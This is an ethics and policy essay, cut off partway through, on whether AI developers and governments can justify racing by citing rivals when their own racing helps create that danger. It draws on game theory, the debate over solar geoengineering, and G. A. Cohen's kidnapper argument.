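# Self-generated urgency in the AI race: when developers help create the emergency they cite

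## The argument from urgency and how a racer can make its premise true

The companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence often defend their speed by arguing that someone less careful will build the same systems anyway, so the careful should get there first. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab could align and monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling them responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

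Both men could be right. If nobody can safely keep up this speed and nobody can slow down, everybody will carry on doing something they believe to be unsafe, each citing the others as the reason. Bessent's sentence would be about as true if a Chinese minister said it with the countries swapped.

An urgency argument holds that a danger is near and that only fast action will avert or reduce it. Often the speaker does not contribute to the danger. For example, an astronomer who asks for money to deflect a comet does not make the comet more likely to hit. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of the day), however, is one of the rivals that other developers fear. Its urgency is self-generated, meaning that it rests on a danger the developer helps to create or sustain.

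### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case for speed goes like this:

1. A danger is coming: someone will soon build AI that can do enormous harm.
2. Our rivals will bring it about anyway, whether or not we stop.
3. If we act fast, the danger will be smaller than if we don't.
4. So we must be fast.

Step 1 is a forecast about technology, and people can argue about it without knowing who is speaking. Step 3 is a claim about what the speaker would do with a lead, such as building the technology more safely than the rival or using it to defend everybody else. Step 2 is the race premise, the claim that rivals will go on developing advanced AI whether or not the speaker stops. The speaker's own conduct can affect whether this premise is true, because rivals decide what to do partly by watching the speaker.

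Step 2 requires that our rivals would race even if we stopped, which is easily confused with the weaker claim that they are racing. Much of the evidence people offer for it supports only the weaker claim. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a halt to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly everything). The institute pointed to the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence that Alibaba is racing. But Alibaba made its plans while American companies were racing too, and nobody has tested what it would do if they stopped, so the announcement is weak evidence for the stronger claim.

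*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers an equal disaster. It therefore builds, because that is the lower risk. But the 20 per cent is an estimate of what China would do if the United States held back. If holding back openly, in a way China could check, lowered that figure to 5 per cent, the United States would have reason to hold back by the same comparison.

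### Two races that look alike from inside

Two developers, or two countries, A and B, can each stop or race. The numbers are how well each side thinks it does, with A's first, and higher is better.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people in and around the industry tend to describe their situation this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the phrase to both companies and countries.

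A and B each say that the other will race, and both are telling the truth. Each makes the other's premise true by racing. The premise holds even in its strong form, since B would race even if A had stopped, to get the payoff of 4.

Now change one number. Let the lone racer get 2 instead of 4.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop as well, because 3 beats 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 1 beats 0. Both sides stopping and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game (also a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game).

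The outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, then stopping is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Stopping is therefore better for A when *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, stopping is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B to stop.

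In the assurance game, a racer can make the race premise true by acting on it. A races because it fears that B will. That gives B a new reason to race, and B's racing then confirms A's fear. A is now right that B is racing, but may well be wrong that B would race even if A stopped. Neither side will find out whether the other would stop too while both keep racing.

### What decides which race it is

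One reason a lone racer would get only 2 is that the danger falls on the winner too, which makes winning worth less. The AI researcher Katja Grace illustrated this in Time in 2023 with a crowd standing on thin ice and riches on the far shore. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. If the ice breaks, the lone sprinter falls in with everyone else.

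*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) puts the same idea into a formula for two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most work. The formula compares what a country gains by racing alone with the harm both countries suffer if either one cuts corners. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth nothing. Two equally careful countries each have a 50 per cent chance of coming first, and a country that races alone raises its chance to 80 per cent. Its gain is 30 per cent of 10, which is 3. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 3 and in an assurance game if it is above 3.

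That model strengthens the racer's case by assuming that a single country cutting corners is enough to cause the whole shared cost. If the rival is already racing, then joining in does no further damage. But if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, racing in reply adds a danger that the formula leaves out, and step 3 of the urgency argument gets harder to defend.

A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely catastrophe has to be before the race becomes an assurance game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. One reader objected that the people in charge might value winning much more highly if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. That seems right, and it raises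 the threshold considerably, to 50 per cent if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad.

The graver the shared danger in step 1 of the urgency argument, the less a lone racer stands to gain, and the less reason there is to think that a clear-sighted rival would race against someone who had stopped. So a stronger step 1 makes step 2 less plausible. Katzke and Futerman build their whole case on a similar tension. They argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it look ruinous for both sides.

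A defender of speed can reply that the danger Bessent had in mind, China pulling ahead, is not shared. Making that danger worse for the loser never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because if B stops, A still gets 3 from stopping and 2 from racing. But A must then be surer that B will stop. If the lone stopper's payoff is −10 instead of 0, A needs to be about 92 per cent sure before stopping is the better bet. Katzke and Futerman answer that the required confidence falls as joint restraint becomes more attractive relative to a joint race, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But they also assume that the first to superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which makes stopping alone catastrophic. The first effect lowers the required confidence and the second raises it, and it is not obvious which is larger.

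The rival may also fail to see the danger, or see it and be desperate. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive, whatever the real cost is. In a region of their model that they call Subversion, the leading country prefers to stop, but the one behind races anyway because it sees a small chance to overtake. The race premise, in its strong form, is then true for the leader, and nobody can fairly say that the leader's own racing made it true.

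The reward for unsafe development also tends to come before the harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe move earns more in every round: 2.4 against 1 if the other player is safe, and 2 against 0.6 if not. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not erase their winnings. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, the safe pair can expect to finish ahead, despite earning less in each round.

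### Whether the danger is real, and who may cite it

Suppose A and B are stuck in the bad equilibrium of the assurance game, where both race. The danger is real, and their racing is part of it. If A has no way to reassure B, perhaps it should keep racing for now, since stopping alone gets it a payoff of 0. It is much less clear whether A may justify its racing by pointing to B's, because A's racing is the reason B races.

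Critics and developers both confuse these three questions. A critic who catches a developer intensifying the race may conclude that the danger is hype, or that the developer should shut down tomorrow regardless of what anyone else does, but neither conclusion follows. A developer who has shown that the danger is real may act as though it had also shown that it, in particular, was entitled to hurry, which doesn't follow either. Whether a danger exists and what would reduce it don't depend on who is speaking, but whether a speaker may use the danger as a justification depends on what that speaker has been doing.

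To judge that, one needs to know who produces the danger, what would remain of it if only the claimant stopped, what would remain if everyone did, and what the claimant is doing to end it.

Responsibility for the danger differs by degree. The astronomer has none, while a frontier developer has some, and the company that sets the pace has more than a company well behind the leaders.

We can investigate the strong form of the race premise by asking how much of the emergency would remain if the developer citing it stopped racing. Nearly all of it might remain, as when a leader faces a desperate laggard. A good deal less might remain if rivals are racing mainly because that developer is, or if each additional racer adds to the danger.

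Asking what danger would remain if everyone stopped helps separate the danger that comes from the technology from the danger that comes from the rivalry, a distinction that Abraham and colleagues set out to make visible. Some danger could remain. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the best AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove that risk until safety research catches up with the systems that already exist. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would also remain in circulation after a halt, since nobody can recall them.

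Statements of support for a slowdown are poor evidence that a claimant is working to end the danger. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The companies may be in an assurance game after all, but their agreement doesn't prove it. In both of the earlier tables, each side does better when the other stops, even if it fully intends to race itself, so a rival in either game would be glad to say that everyone should slow down.

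Letting others inspect its work is a better sign of a developer's intentions, because a developer planning a secret sprint would lose the most by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, that mutual racing is no longer stable when risk is high, and that either racing or restraint can hold in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since it can then build a long lead before its rival can respond. A developer that says it would stop if the others did can therefore make restraint easier while the race is still running, by showing the others how capable its unreleased models are.

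## The climate emergency case for solar geoengineering

For twenty years, climate scientists and philosophers have argued about a climate emergency that people are still causing. Some of them expect people to keep causing it, so they want to prepare a drastic remedy, solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, balloons or aircraft would carry a sulphur gas to the stratosphere, where it would form fine sulphate particles that reflect light.

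Volcanoes already cool the Earth by putting sulphur into the stratosphere. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, it added about 10 million tonnes, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5°C cooler over the following year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, used the eruption as a reference point in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the essay that made geoengineering a respectable subject to study.

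### Crutzen's reason for wanting the research

Crutzen argued from the fact that cleaning up air pollution saves lives but adds to global warming. Burning fossil fuels puts sulphur into the lower atmosphere, and polluting particles cause more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but they also cool the planet. Sulphate lasts a year or two in the stratosphere and only about a week lower down, so a few per cent of the sulphur would produce the same cooling if it were released in the stratosphere. Crutzen estimated that releasing 1 to 2 million tonnes a year would make up for the cooling lost to cleaner air and would cost $25 billion to $50 billion a year, and that the climate would start to respond within about six months.

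Crutzen thought cutting greenhouse gases would be a far better way out of the dilemma. But stabilising carbon dioxide would have required cutting emissions by 60 to 80 per cent, and they had just risen by 2 per cent in a single year. He called the attempts so far "grossly unsuccessful" and the hope of deep enough cuts "a pious wish". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner concludes in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010) that this political failure mattered more to Crutzen than the air pollution did. That seems right, since by Crutzen's own account cutting greenhouse gases would have resolved the dilemma.

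Crutzen asked only for research, starting with computer models and then small tests in the atmosphere, and warned against using the idea to justify weak climate policy. He expected the research to take 20 years, according to BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur?*. Those 20 years have passed, and his pessimism about emissions was justified. SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a set of reflections on the essay, reports that carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 per cent above their 2006 level.

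### Arming the future

Gardiner calls the reasoning behind Crutzen's proposal the "Arm the Future" argument, or AFA, and sets it out in nine steps:

- **AFA1.** The best response to climate change, by a long way, is to cut global emissions.
- **AFA2.** Over the past fifteen years or so, the world has made little progress on that.
- **AFA3.** There is little reason to expect better in the near future.
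- **AFA4.** Without very large cuts soon, people may one day (probably fifty or more years from now) have to choose between catastrophic climate impacts and geoengineering.
- **AFA5.** Both options are bad.
- **AFA6.** Geoengineering is the less bad one.
- **AFA7.** So people who have to choose between them should choose geoengineering.
- **AFA8.** They won't be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
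- **AFA9.** So serious research has to start now.

AFA5 to AFA7 form a lesser-evil argument, which justifies a bad act on the ground that the only alternative is worse. AFA8 gives the reason for acting soon. Like the race premise in AI developers' argument, AFA3 predicts that people will keep doing something harmful, and every later step depends on that prediction.

Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, locates the whole dispute at this point. People who assume the move away from fossil fuels will be too slow see research as a workable way to limit the damage, while those who think a fast and fairly just transition is still politically possible see it as diverting money and time from safer solutions. AFA3 also means something different depending on who asserts it, because an atmospheric chemist can only forecast that governments won't cut emissions, whereas the government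 of a large emitter can prove the forecast wrong.

Gardiner is suspicious of emergency arguments in general, because people who make them are usually asking for an exemption from the ordinary rules. In a later article, *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, he complains that desperation has become "a trump card" in the policy debate.

### Research that brings the emergency on

The Arm the Future argument assumes that the decision to do research has no effect on whether the nightmare arrives. Gardiner doubts this. If the prospect of a technical fix makes politicians relax about emissions, the research helps to make AFA3 true and so to bring about the forced choice in AFA4.

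When Crutzen's essay appeared, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt told reporters that some people who wanted to do nothing about greenhouse gases would seize on an idea like this. In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering* (2011), the ethicist Clive Hamilton called it virtually certain that research would weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, describes how geoengineering could slow emissions cuts even if nobody is looking for an excuse to delay. If we should adopt geoengineering because it would reduce the costs of warming, the same reasoning favours slower cuts, since a slow energy transition is cheaper than a fast one as long as something else holds off the consequences. Economists who add geoengineering to their climate models get that result. Clark calculates from one 2018 study that the "optimal" policy would then allow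 about 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide, or roughly 15 years of today's emissions. Almost everyone in the field says that geoengineering is no substitute for cutting emissions, but Clark argues that this agreement is superficial, because people agree only that it shouldn't replace the cuts entirely and disagree about whether it is a good reason to make them more slowly.

This evidence shows where certain arguments lead, but it doesn't show what governments have done. By Gardiner's figures, global emissions rose by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005, when hardly anyone was studying geoengineering. They have risen by a little over 25 per cent in the longer period since. They might have risen less without the research, but governments were plainly failing to cut emissions without it. The research could also have the opposite effect. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, notes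 that countries might cut emissions faster if they feared that another country would geoengineer alone. The worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore reasonable, but nobody has yet shown it to be true.

AI developers are more exposed to Gardiner's objection than geoengineering researchers are. Spraying sulphur emits too little carbon dioxide to matter here, so geoengineering research can worsen warming only indirectly, through its influence on politics, and Gardiner has to conjecture that link. A developer that builds a more powerful model to get ahead of a reckless rival adds to the danger much more directly, because more powerful models are what people are afraid of, though it may build its model more carefully than the rival would have.

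### The child in the pond

If you walk past a pond and see a small child drowning within easy reach, nobody thinks you should work out how the child got there or whose job it is to help before you pull the child out. Gardiner uses this example to show why the history of an emergency stops mattering once the emergency has arrived. The example would work just as well if you had pushed the child in.

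But even on the Arm the Future argument, the climate emergency hasn't arrived yet. Someone planning for future drownings has time to ask why children fall into the pond, and may do better to build a low wall around it. For the climate, Gardiner suggests a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030, a stockpile of solar panels, or an international scheme for climate refugees. AFA8 omits these options, as if geoengineering research were the only useful thing people today could leave behind.

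Much of the urgency in AI also concerns systems that don't exist yet. A developer who warns that a rival will build something terrible in two years is predicting a future emergency, and needs to explain why nobody can put safeguards in place before then.

Gardiner also objects to the word "we" in the claim that we may face a terrible choice and should prepare for it. The people failing to cut emissions are alive now, but the people facing the choice will mostly live later. He argues that preparing for a disaster is different when your own wrongdoing will cause it. People who put others in a terrible position owe them more than "an evil way out". They also owe them help in finding a better one, and compensation if the better one is costly. In an extreme case, the people responsible might have to run the risk themselves by trying geoengineering in their own lifetimes. They owe even more if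 they let the crisis develop partly because they knew that somebody else would have to deal with it.

Gardiner shows how odd this reasoning can look with a parallel argument about a family. Climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and the family may then have to fight or starve. Fighting is less bad than starving, and nobody can fight well without preparation, so the parents should take the children out of school now and train them in combat. Each step matches one in the Arm the Future argument, yet Gardiner thinks it plausible that a family that devoted itself to this plan today would be evading its responsibilities.

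None of this shows that geoengineering research is wrong. A large emitter could accept all of it and still fund the research, compensation and emission cuts together. But it can't present the research alone as meeting its obligations.

### Replies to Gardiner

Gardiner goes further and suggests that a climate emergency might be a true moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. He compares it to *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a mother must give up one of her two children or see the Nazis kill both. He thinks that even if geoengineering were the best option available, choosing it might mar the lives of those who chose it.

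Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, replies that this leaves people without guidance exactly when they need it. If everything is forbidden, they have no moral reason to pick an option that does far less harm than the rest. Svoboda considers an exception for people who create their own dilemmas. If I promise to watch a film with George at six o'clock and to go for a walk with Terrence at the same time, I will wrong at least one of them, and it will be my own fault.

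A dilemma is self-imposed only if the person facing it created it, and Svoboda argues that this often won't be true of a climate emergency. A later generation may inherit the emergency. A small island state may face the loss of its territory after emitting next to nothing. Or the group that has to act may include both guilty and innocent members, and the guilt of some can't make the whole group's action wrong.

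Svoboda prefers to say that such people should do the best thing available and feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Williams's example was a careful driver who kills a child running into the road. We would wonder about a driver who felt no more regret than a bystander. Similarly, people who spray sulphur should regret the past failures that made it necessary and the harm they cause, even if they were right to do it.

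Freiman defends the conditional claim that if we really are forced to choose between environmental catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, we ought to geoengineer. He adds that the researchers needn't have failed morally, since they may be campaigning for emission cuts but want a backup plan because they expect to lose. He quotes Christopher Preston, who argued in *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2011) that the moral damage was already done when we failed to cut emissions, and that geoengineering might even be a way of making amends.

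Svoboda and Freiman are persuasive about the person who already has to choose, but much less so about the people bringing that choice about. Freiman's conditional can be true even if its "if" clause is false, and much of Gardiner's case concerns whether anyone will be forced to choose and what the people forcing that choice would owe.

Svoboda's point about who caused the emergency also doesn't apply well to AI. Frontier developers sustain the race at the same time as they appeal to it, often through the same executives. A leading developer that says it has no good options looks more like the man who promised to be in two places at once, while a small company or country that has built nothing dangerous is closer to the islanders.

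### Recognising the emergency in time

AFA4 describes a moment when people can see a catastrophe coming and still do something about it. Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, doubted that such a moment was likely. The catastrophe usually cited is a tipping point, where part of the climate system moves into a new state and doesn't easily move back.

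Ice sheets and large forests tip slowly. During rapid warming they may give no reliable warning, and by the time anyone notices, the old state may be impossible to restore. Sillmann and colleagues pointed to evidence that warmer seas had already tipped the West Antarctic ice sheet, yet nobody had declared an emergency. Monsoons can shift abruptly, but they are regional, while stratospheric sulphate affects the whole planet and could disturb rainfall further. Scientists would also have to work out the dose using the same models that had failed to predict the tipping point.

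One way around this is to start spraying before any warning appears, but *Climate engineering reconsidered* finds it unclear whether the benefit would justify the new dangers. Crutzen suggested simpler triggers, such as warming of more than 2°C or a rise faster than 0.2°C per decade, which can be checked with temperature measurements alone. But someone still has to decide that crossing such a threshold is an emergency, which is what Sillmann and colleagues mean when they say that emergencies are "declared" and never "discovered".

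Declaring a climate emergency can suspend normal politics, and some people like the idea for that reason. According to a workshop report published under the auspices of NASA, which Hamilton quotes, "ideological objections to solar radiation management may be swept aside" in a crisis. The report describes this as an "obvious political advantage".

By 2015 some researchers wanted to drop the emergency case. Joshua Horton, a signatory of the Sillmann commentary, argued in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (2015) that the science of tipping points was too unsettled to support the emergency case, and he proposed a different approach. Advocates of research increasingly compared the risks of geoengineering with the risks of going without it. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) traces this "risk-risk" framing through reports from the US National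 Academy of Sciences, the UN Environment Programme and the White House.

The new framing drops the sudden crisis but can keep AFA3. Legal Planet quotes the economist Gernot Wagner comparing geoengineering with "the risks of unmitigated climate change". This comparison assumes that governments will fail to bring warming under control, and it makes geoengineering look better than it would if they were succeeding.

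In 2025 Clark pressed modellers to be clearer about which case they were making. Economists who build geoengineering into an ideal climate policy now treat it as an ordinary policy rather than a response to somebody's future failure, and Clark thinks they need to defend it as an ordinary policy. The older emergency language is still in use, however. In a 2026 contribution to SRM360, the climate modeller Govindasamy Bala thanked Crutzen for urging people to study "emergency response options".

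### What is left when the emitters stop

People are responsible for both global warming and the danger from AI, but the two differ in how much of the danger would remain after those people stopped contributing to it.

According to Gardiner in 2010, a typical carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air for several hundred years, and 10 to 15 per cent of the gas remains after ten thousand years and 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. Climate modellers now generally expect the global temperature to stop rising around when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and then to stay roughly level for decades. This is because the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface slightly, but also keep warming from heat already trapped, which warms the surface slightly, and the two effects roughly cancel.

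So if every emitter stopped tomorrow, the world would stay about as warm as it is now. There would still be heatwaves for sulphate to take the edge off, and people who had done everything right from that day on could still have a reason to use it. A dangerous AI system that nobody has built yet leaves nothing comparable behind. If nobody builds it, it harms nobody. (Systems that already exist are more like carbon dioxide in this respect, since a model's skill at breaking into software doesn't go away when its developer pauses.)

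The contrast with AI is only partial, because much of the climate danger hasn't happened yet either. Crutzen was worried about warming of perhaps 5°C, most of it from carbon dioxide that people had not yet emitted. AFA4 likewise assumes that people will keep failing to cut emissions. That part of the danger would disappear if all the emitters stopped, just as the danger from unbuilt AI would if all the developers did. The case for geoengineering is stronger when it concerns the warming that past emissions have already caused, which has no counterpart in an urgency argument about a rival's next model.

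Geoengineering could also create a lasting danger. Crutzen thought that people could stop the spraying at short notice if it went wrong, and that the atmosphere would recover within a few years. But if emissions continue while the sulphate masks their warming effect, stopping releases the masked warming all at once, which climate scientists call termination shock. Clark compares the result to addiction. Later generations would have to keep spraying until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide, and removing 30 billion tonnes a year from the air by machine would take more than half as much energy as the world uses today. They would have a strong urgency argument for continuing to spray, because of a danger we had created.

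The people who argue for geoengineering are also often not the largest emitters. Hamilton observes that many of the scientists who defend the research had supported strong emission cuts and were alarmed when politicians failed to act. He thinks the Maldives, a low-lying state with almost no influence over global emissions, would have a strong moral case for spraying sulphate to save itself. However, the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Who May Geoengineer?* (2017) argues that even the countries that suffer most from climate change and gained least from fossil fuels could not justify risky geoengineering as self-defence or civil disobedience.

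Hamilton is much more critical of governments and fossil fuel companies that have the power to cut emissions, or at least to stop obstructing the cuts. When they say that acting is pointless because others won't, he replies that they are claiming to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma when they are free to act. He expected them to avoid talk of a climate emergency, since stressing the danger would only draw attention to their own part in it.

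Frontier developers describe the danger of advanced AI in stark terms while building it, so they are closer to an oil company asking for a sulphate programme than to Crutzen. The philosopher G. A. Cohen devised an interpersonal test of whether an argument still justifies a policy when it comes from the people whose choices make its premises true. Crutzen could pass this test easily because he could not cut global emissions himself.

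## The kidnapper's argument: when the speaker makes the premise true

The interpersonal test came out of a dispute about income tax. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British finance minister, cut the top rate from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut said that at the old rate talented people would work less hard and the poor would end up worse off. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the Tanner Lectures he gave at Stanford University, accepted for the sake of argument that this was true. But he doubted that the talented people could say it to the poor, and he explained why with an argument about a kidnapping:

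1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper won't return this child unless its parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

A family friend might tell the parents of a kidnapped child, "Children should be with their parents, and the kidnapper won't return yours unless you pay him, so you should pay him." This may be good advice. Paying gives in to a vile threat and might encourage other kidnappers, but so much is at stake that parents are often right to pay. The kidnapper could make the same argument himself, with "I won't return yours unless you pay me" as the second premise. He would be appealing to the same principle and the same fact as the friend to reach the same conclusion, so his argument is sound if the friend's is.

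The kidnapper should still be ashamed to use the argument, because he alone makes its second premise true. Anyone who asserts that premise may have to show that it is true, perhaps by producing the ransom note. Only the kidnapper also has to justify making it true, and he can't.

The parents still have just as much reason to pay. Cohen points out that the kidnapper may even help them by telling them what he wants. So people can have good reason to act on an argument even when the person making it can't use it to justify himself.

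### What the test shows about an argument

Policies often rest on predictions about how people will behave. "We should do A because they will do B" may be a good reason for doing A, but Cohen calls the justification comprehensive only if they are also justified in doing B. Many sensible policies don't meet this standard, including prison sentences that deter burglars, since burglars aren't justified in burgling.

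In the interpersonal test, we imagine any member of society giving the argument to any other. If some speakers would have to justify their own behaviour and couldn't, the argument doesn't provide a comprehensive justification, no matter who uses it.

One speaker's embarrassment counts against an argument even when somebody else makes it, because the argument relies on the same unjustified behaviour in both cases. The third person only makes this easier to overlook. Cohen gives the example of British academics who said that their pay had to rise because academics would otherwise leave for better salaries abroad. Many of those who were tempted to leave said "Academics will go abroad" and avoided saying "We'll go abroad". Their wording made their own decision sound like an event outside their control, whereas the first person would naturally have raised the question of whether they ought to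 go.

Cohen compares people who refuse to answer such questions, claiming they owe nobody an answer, to people asking to be treated like Martians. We might predict what Martians will do and prepare for it, but we wouldn't expect them to discuss it with us. That may sometimes be the right way to treat a foreign power, but a company that presents itself as the public's partner in making AI safe can hardly ask for it.

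Some people who make a premise true still pass the test, because they can justify their choice. Cohen allows that overworked surgeons, whose lives would be miserable if they kept up their hours at the higher tax rate, could explain to the poor why they would work less.

### Two threats that mirror each other

When Cohen gave his lectures, Lithuania was trying to leave the Soviet Union. He imagined the generals in Moscow telling the Lithuanian leaders that widespread bloodshed should be avoided and that the army would intervene if Lithuania persisted, so the leaders should give up. The Lithuanians could agree that bloodshed should be avoided, but reply that they would persist even if the army intervened, so the generals should stay at home.

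Both arguments may have true premises, and neither is better reasoned than the other. To get further, each side has to justify what it intends to do. Cohen says that if both accept this, each will try to show that the other's factual premise, "whether true or not, should be false". One side may have a much better justification than the other. For example, a people's claim to govern itself could justify persisting even if nothing could justify sending in the tanks.

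Rivals in an AI race are in a similar position, since each can cite the other's racing to justify its own. If that is their only justification, neither has given a reason for the race as a whole. Exchanging these arguments would lead them towards stopping together, unless one could defend racing against a rival that had stopped.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a related point about harm to AI systems, though without using Cohen's test. In its example, a fictional company called OpenMind creates a digital copy of a human mind and mistreats it while making it safe. OpenMind might argue that this is the lesser evil, because if it took the time to treat such minds well, less ethical rivals would overtake it and treat them worse. The paper calls this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that act on it produce the competition they all fear. The paper concedes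 that this objection may not settle the matter, since the ethics of technological races is difficult, but it places a special burden on the front runner to avoid feeding the race.

### One argument from three speakers

Cohen was writing about taxes, so applying his test to the AI race means extending it to a case he didn't discuss. Suppose that only five companies can build a certain powerful and dangerous kind of AI, and that a government is thinking of slowing one of them down. Somebody objects:

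1. The most careful company should build this AI first.
2. Its rivals will build it whether or not that company stops.
3. So the government should let that company hurry.

If the speaker is an outside adviser with no stake in any of the companies, the government can ask how she knows that the rivals would carry on. But it makes no sense to ask her to justify why they would, since she can say that it has nothing to do with her.

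If the company itself makes the argument, it needs the same evidence as the adviser, but the government can also ask how much its rivals are hurrying because of it, and what it has done to make stopping easier for them. The other four companies can make the same argument about their own rivals, so each company is also one of the rivals in the other four's arguments. Even if a company can do nothing about its rivals, it is helping to make the premise true for them.

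Suppose all five companies come to the government together. They can't say that their rivals will build the AI anyway, because those rivals are part of the group. They can only say that they are going to build it, and the government can ask them why. They might reply that the AI will bring enormous benefits, which could be a good reason to build it but isn't the reason they started with. They might warn that a sixth company will soon catch up, but if that company is two years behind, the five could slow down for much of that time and still be ahead. If they say they can't trust one another to stop, they should be asking the government to restrain all five.

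Cohen noticed that the argument for the tax cut is most shameful when it seems most apt. The worse off the poor are, the more it matters to help them, and the worse it looks for rich people to make that help depend on lower taxes. Similarly, the more terrible this AI would be in careless hands, the stronger the adviser's case for having a careful company build it first, and the harder it is for the five together to explain why they are building it at all.

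### Does the test only attack the speaker?

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. An example would be concluding that the child isn't missing because the kidnapper is a bad man, or that China isn't racing because an American company says it is. Cohen avoids the fallacy by not disputing the factual premise. He questions the speaker's conduct because the premise is about that conduct. International law has a comparable rule that can stop a state from pleading necessity if it helped cause the emergency.

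The listener isn't always obliged to go along, even when the premise is true. Cohen thinks poor voters could reasonably support higher taxes, even if this left them somewhat worse off, because they don't want to give in to people who insist on being rich. Defying a natural obstacle like a mountain would be silly, but the rich can choose to behave differently. Defiance is harder to recommend with AI, because if the race premise is true and a government ignores it out of indignation, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in that decision.

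Some advocates of racing aren't trying to justify themselves to the whole world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as the claim that a country should race if doing so serves its own interests. Someone who holds this view won't mind if the argument fails to convince anyone in Beijing, and Cohen's test doesn't settle which people owe one another a justification. But an American who argues from the national interest presumably owes one to other Americans, who are also exposed to whatever American companies build.

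A developer could object that it makes the race premise only partly true, whereas the kidnapper makes his premise true alone. Cohen answers with the example of a large band of kidnappers, in which any one member could leave and the others would still hold the child. That doesn't justify a member in telling the parents, "Giving us the money is the only way you will get your child back." He may be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but he can't say that the result has nothing to do with him.

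The reply applies less well to rivals than to accomplices. The kidnappers want the same thing, while each AI developer would like the others to give up. Cohen thinks that people can share responsibility without being organised, which seems right, but each developer's share depends on how much that developer affects the others.

### Racers who would like to stop

The kidnapper can end the crisis whenever he likes by letting the child go, but a developer that stops may only hand the lead to someone worse. The developer may therefore sincerely want the race to end and still think it has to keep competing. This difference gives it a possible answer to the demand for justification.

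The legal philosopher William Edmundson examines a similar attitude among rich people who think the state should tax them more but don't feel obliged to give the money away themselves. Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, argues that if you ought to be made to do something, you ought to do it without being made to. He tests this on a series of cases, three of which help with AI:

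- **The boulder.** A group is trapped in a cave behind a boulder that will move only if everyone pulls on a rope. If nobody else will pull, you have no duty to pull alone, but nobody has reason to make you pull alone either.
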